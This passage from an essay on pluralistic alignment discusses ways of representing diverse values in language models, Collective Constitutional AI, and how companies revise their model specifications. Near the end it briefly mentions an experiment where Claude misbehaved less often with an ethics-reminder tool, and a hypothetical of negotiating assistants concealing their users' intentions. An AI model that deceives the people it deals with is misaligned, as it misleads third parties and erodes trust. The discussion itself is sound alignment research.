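Collecting varied values doesn't determine what a model should do with them when someone asks a question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three possibilities:

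- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular view when asked.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose someone asks whether grown children should take an ageing parent into their home. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people consider this a duty, 36% think each family should decide, and 4% hold a new view, that public care should free children from the expectation.

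| Kind of pluralism | What the user sees | What happens to the new view |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every view that counts as reasonable | It appears only if 4% support is enough to count |
| Steerable | The view the user asks for | It appears if the user knows to ask for it |
| Distributional | One view, chosen in proportion to its support | About one user in 25 sees it |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could set a minimum level of support for an answer to count as reasonable. With a threshold of 10%, a model would show a new view below that level only to people who asked for it, which could slow the view's spread. But with no threshold, a model might present a baseless claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if it has either substantial public support or suggestive evidence, so a well-argued new view could qualify before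 it became popular, though someone would still have to judge the argument.

Distributional pluralism gives the new view some exposure without requiring it to pass a threshold, but it repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It suits simulated surveys better than advice, where a person who asks twice might get opposite answers. It also needs a reference population, and there is no obvious one for a chatbot used worldwide.

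Steerable pluralism avoids choosing one population's views for everybody, but it may create a separate feedback loop for each user. A model that adopts a user's views and keeps applying them resembles the personal assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' equations, which pulls people towards their own past. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. A model may adjust its tone or style to fit the conversation, but should depart from defaults such as objectivity only when a user explicitly asks. The user then at least knows that the answer follows a viewpoint they chose. This doesn't help people who have never heard of the alternatives, so a personal assistant would also need to mention other views occasionally.

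None of these approaches removes the need for a default. Someone who asks for a speech for a parent's eightieth birthday wants one speech, not three with different views of what children owe their parents. Presenting every view is also a default, since it treats the question as open. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback when the model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it.

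### Training towards a chosen mix of views

Earlier systems for presenting several views could be cumbersome. For example, one by Feng and colleagues consulted a separate model for each community and used another to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

Dierking and colleagues propose controlling how often each view appears across many answers, a method they call stance-distribution matching. The developer sets a target share q(s) for each view s. Training still rewards good answers but penalises the model when its mix of views departs from the target. If p(s) is the view's share under ordinary RLHF, its best new share is

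p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly).

In the earlier example of an invented practice, a slightly higher reward for approving answers raised approval from 41% to 99%. Suppose the developer wants 80% approval, the rate among recent writers. Setting α to 0.5 lowers approval only to 95%. Setting it to 1 gives exactly 80% and lowers the average reward by 0.019, about a fifth of the difference in reward between the two answers. In theory, the method changes only how often each view appears, not the quality of the answers expressing it.

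The only test so far is preliminary and covers two settings with a Llama 3 model. Training pushed the model towards one side of a rewarded value dimension, while its mix of views on a second dimension moved closer to the target. The trade-off is clearer in the recognition training, which restored steerability but slightly weakened the trained default.

The practical version of stance-distribution matching pools the answers to all the questions on a dimension, because measuring the mix for each question would take too many samples. This weakness matters for lock-in because a model could reach a target of half traditional and half modern answers by always giving traditional answers about families and modern answers about work. Every user who asked about families would then get a traditional answer.

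The method makes revision easier in one respect. When opinion changes, a developer can change a few target numbers and retrain without collecting a new set of comparisons. But the developer still needs a source for those numbers, and a target copied from this year's survey will be out of date in a few years.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Another approach is to ask the public to write the rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, using Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In that method, the developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements replace some of the human comparisons in preference optimisation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can more easily understand and debate written principles than the individual choices of crowd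 workers.

The process had five steps:

1. Recruit 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Ask them to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. After voting on at least 30, they could add their own.
3. Remove duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training can't fulfil. This left 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants submitted.
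4. Keep the statements with the broadest support, merge similar ones and reword them as instructions.
5. Train one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

Step 4 scored each statement by its support across two groups of participants, rather than by a simple majority. The software sorted participants into these groups by their voting patterns, with 708 people in one and 386 in the other. For each statement, it then multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

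Suppose 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 88% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.71, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

However, the scoring protects a minority from rules it dislikes without helping it add rules it wants. If 95% of the smaller group wants a new rule and only 40% of the larger group agrees, the score is 0.38. New norms usually begin with minority support, so a test of broad consensus will tend to leave them out. Thirty people with an unusual view would probably be placed in one of the two large groups, where even their strong objections would barely affect the score.

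About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and maths (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness. Its 22-point Elo lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

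The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group in the US. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which isn't the same as one that shares their views. Public input can therefore conflict with distributional pluralism, even when both use the same population.

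The process also leaves the model to interpret the principles. One principle is to prefer the answer that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". A model that learned from its corpus to define a family as a married couple with children might judge that definition to be the unbiased one. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct way to measure whether the trained model followed its constitution.

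### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and everyone had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices, rather than voting on rules. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

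People agreed with this automated ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The high overall agreement supports the written rules only indirectly, because the ranking model had also learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes through an automated search and a researcher's reading of participants' responses. The automated search missed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will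 satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several.

Anthropic has recently relied more on selected advisers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that the company consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing its 2026 constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. An older model's norms can therefore reach its successors through the written rules as well as the training data.

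Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These talks could help correct an imbalance found in European survey data, where models match religious people less well than other people. Anthropic presents the talks as a way to influence the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviours it tests. In one experiment inspired by the talks, Claude misbehaved less often when it had a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments at important moments. The experiment measured how well Claude keeps to its norms and did not test whether those norms are right.

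In all of these exercises, the company decides whom to ask and what to do with the answers. The legal publication Lawfare asks whether outside reviewers will ever have meaningful authority to amend Claude's constitution. Without that authority, the company can keep a norm even when public input shows that it is out of date.

### Rules written to be revised

Both companies treat their specifications as provisional. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. All other guidance and training should be consistent with it, so revising the constitution should lead to changes in them too. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds that the document explains the reasons for the company's intentions. Stated reasons make revision easier because readers can see when one no longer holds.

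OpenAI says anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version. It lists "revisability" among its criteria for success, meaning the spec can change as the company learns without becoming an "unstable moving target". The spec has a small set of hard rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. If a default is out of date, users can override it until the company changes it.

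Revising the Model Spec doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the document, and that models sometimes generalise from training in unintended ways. It has published a set of tests covering as much of the Spec as possible, which can help show whether a revision has taken effect.

OpenAI mostly updates its specification in response to public feedback, problems that staff find, policy changes, and new products or abilities. These are unlikely to prompt a review of a norm that nobody notices, which may not even be in the specification. Regular audits could prompt such a review if the company had to respond to them.

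People disagree about how hard the rules should be to revise. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. But if a document is easy to amend, the company could quietly remove a good rule when it becomes inconvenient. Publishing every version reduces this danger without preventing revision, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new.

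### Preparing for changes in advance

Even a company that wants to change a rule may find that it lacks the data, tests and internal agreement to do so quickly. It can prepare some of these before it needs them. For example, a developer might one day want its models to rely more, or less, on their own moral judgement. It could start now by:

- writing an alternative specification and consulting the people who would have to approve it
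- building the training data and tests for the new behaviour
- training a small model on it for internal use
- releasing that model to a limited group, so that problems appear early and the public has time to get used to the idea

This preparation would matter most if AI progress became very fast. Preparing is expensive, though, so a company could do it for only a few behaviours and would have to guess which ones. It would also make harmful changes easier. A company with a tested, partisan version of its chatbot ready to release could give in to political pressure much faster than one that had to build it first. Publishing the alternatives and the conditions for using them would reduce this risk.

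Developers could also try to choose rules that won't need changing. Honesty and impartiality towards governments and companies are plausible candidates, because they seem valuable whether AI systems remain modest tools or become far more capable than people. Few other rules are as safe, and such general principles don't settle specific moral questions, such as whether children have a duty to house their parents.

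A norm is easiest to change before anyone depends on it. When a model gains a new ability, its first default can become a precedent that users, other companies and later models follow. For instance, assistants that negotiate for their users deal with people who never chose to use them. If the first such assistants conceal their user's intentions whenever it helps, people may come to see this as normal, and businesses may design their own systems around it.

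An assistant that can see a room through a camera raises a similar problem. It might infer that a visitor is pregnant or that a couple has been arguing, and its developer must decide whether it should mention this, remember it or ignore it. Few people have settled views on such questions yet, so a survey would give little guidance. The developer could first release the ability to a small group, give different users different defaults, and ask both owners and visitors what they thought before choosing a single default for everyone.
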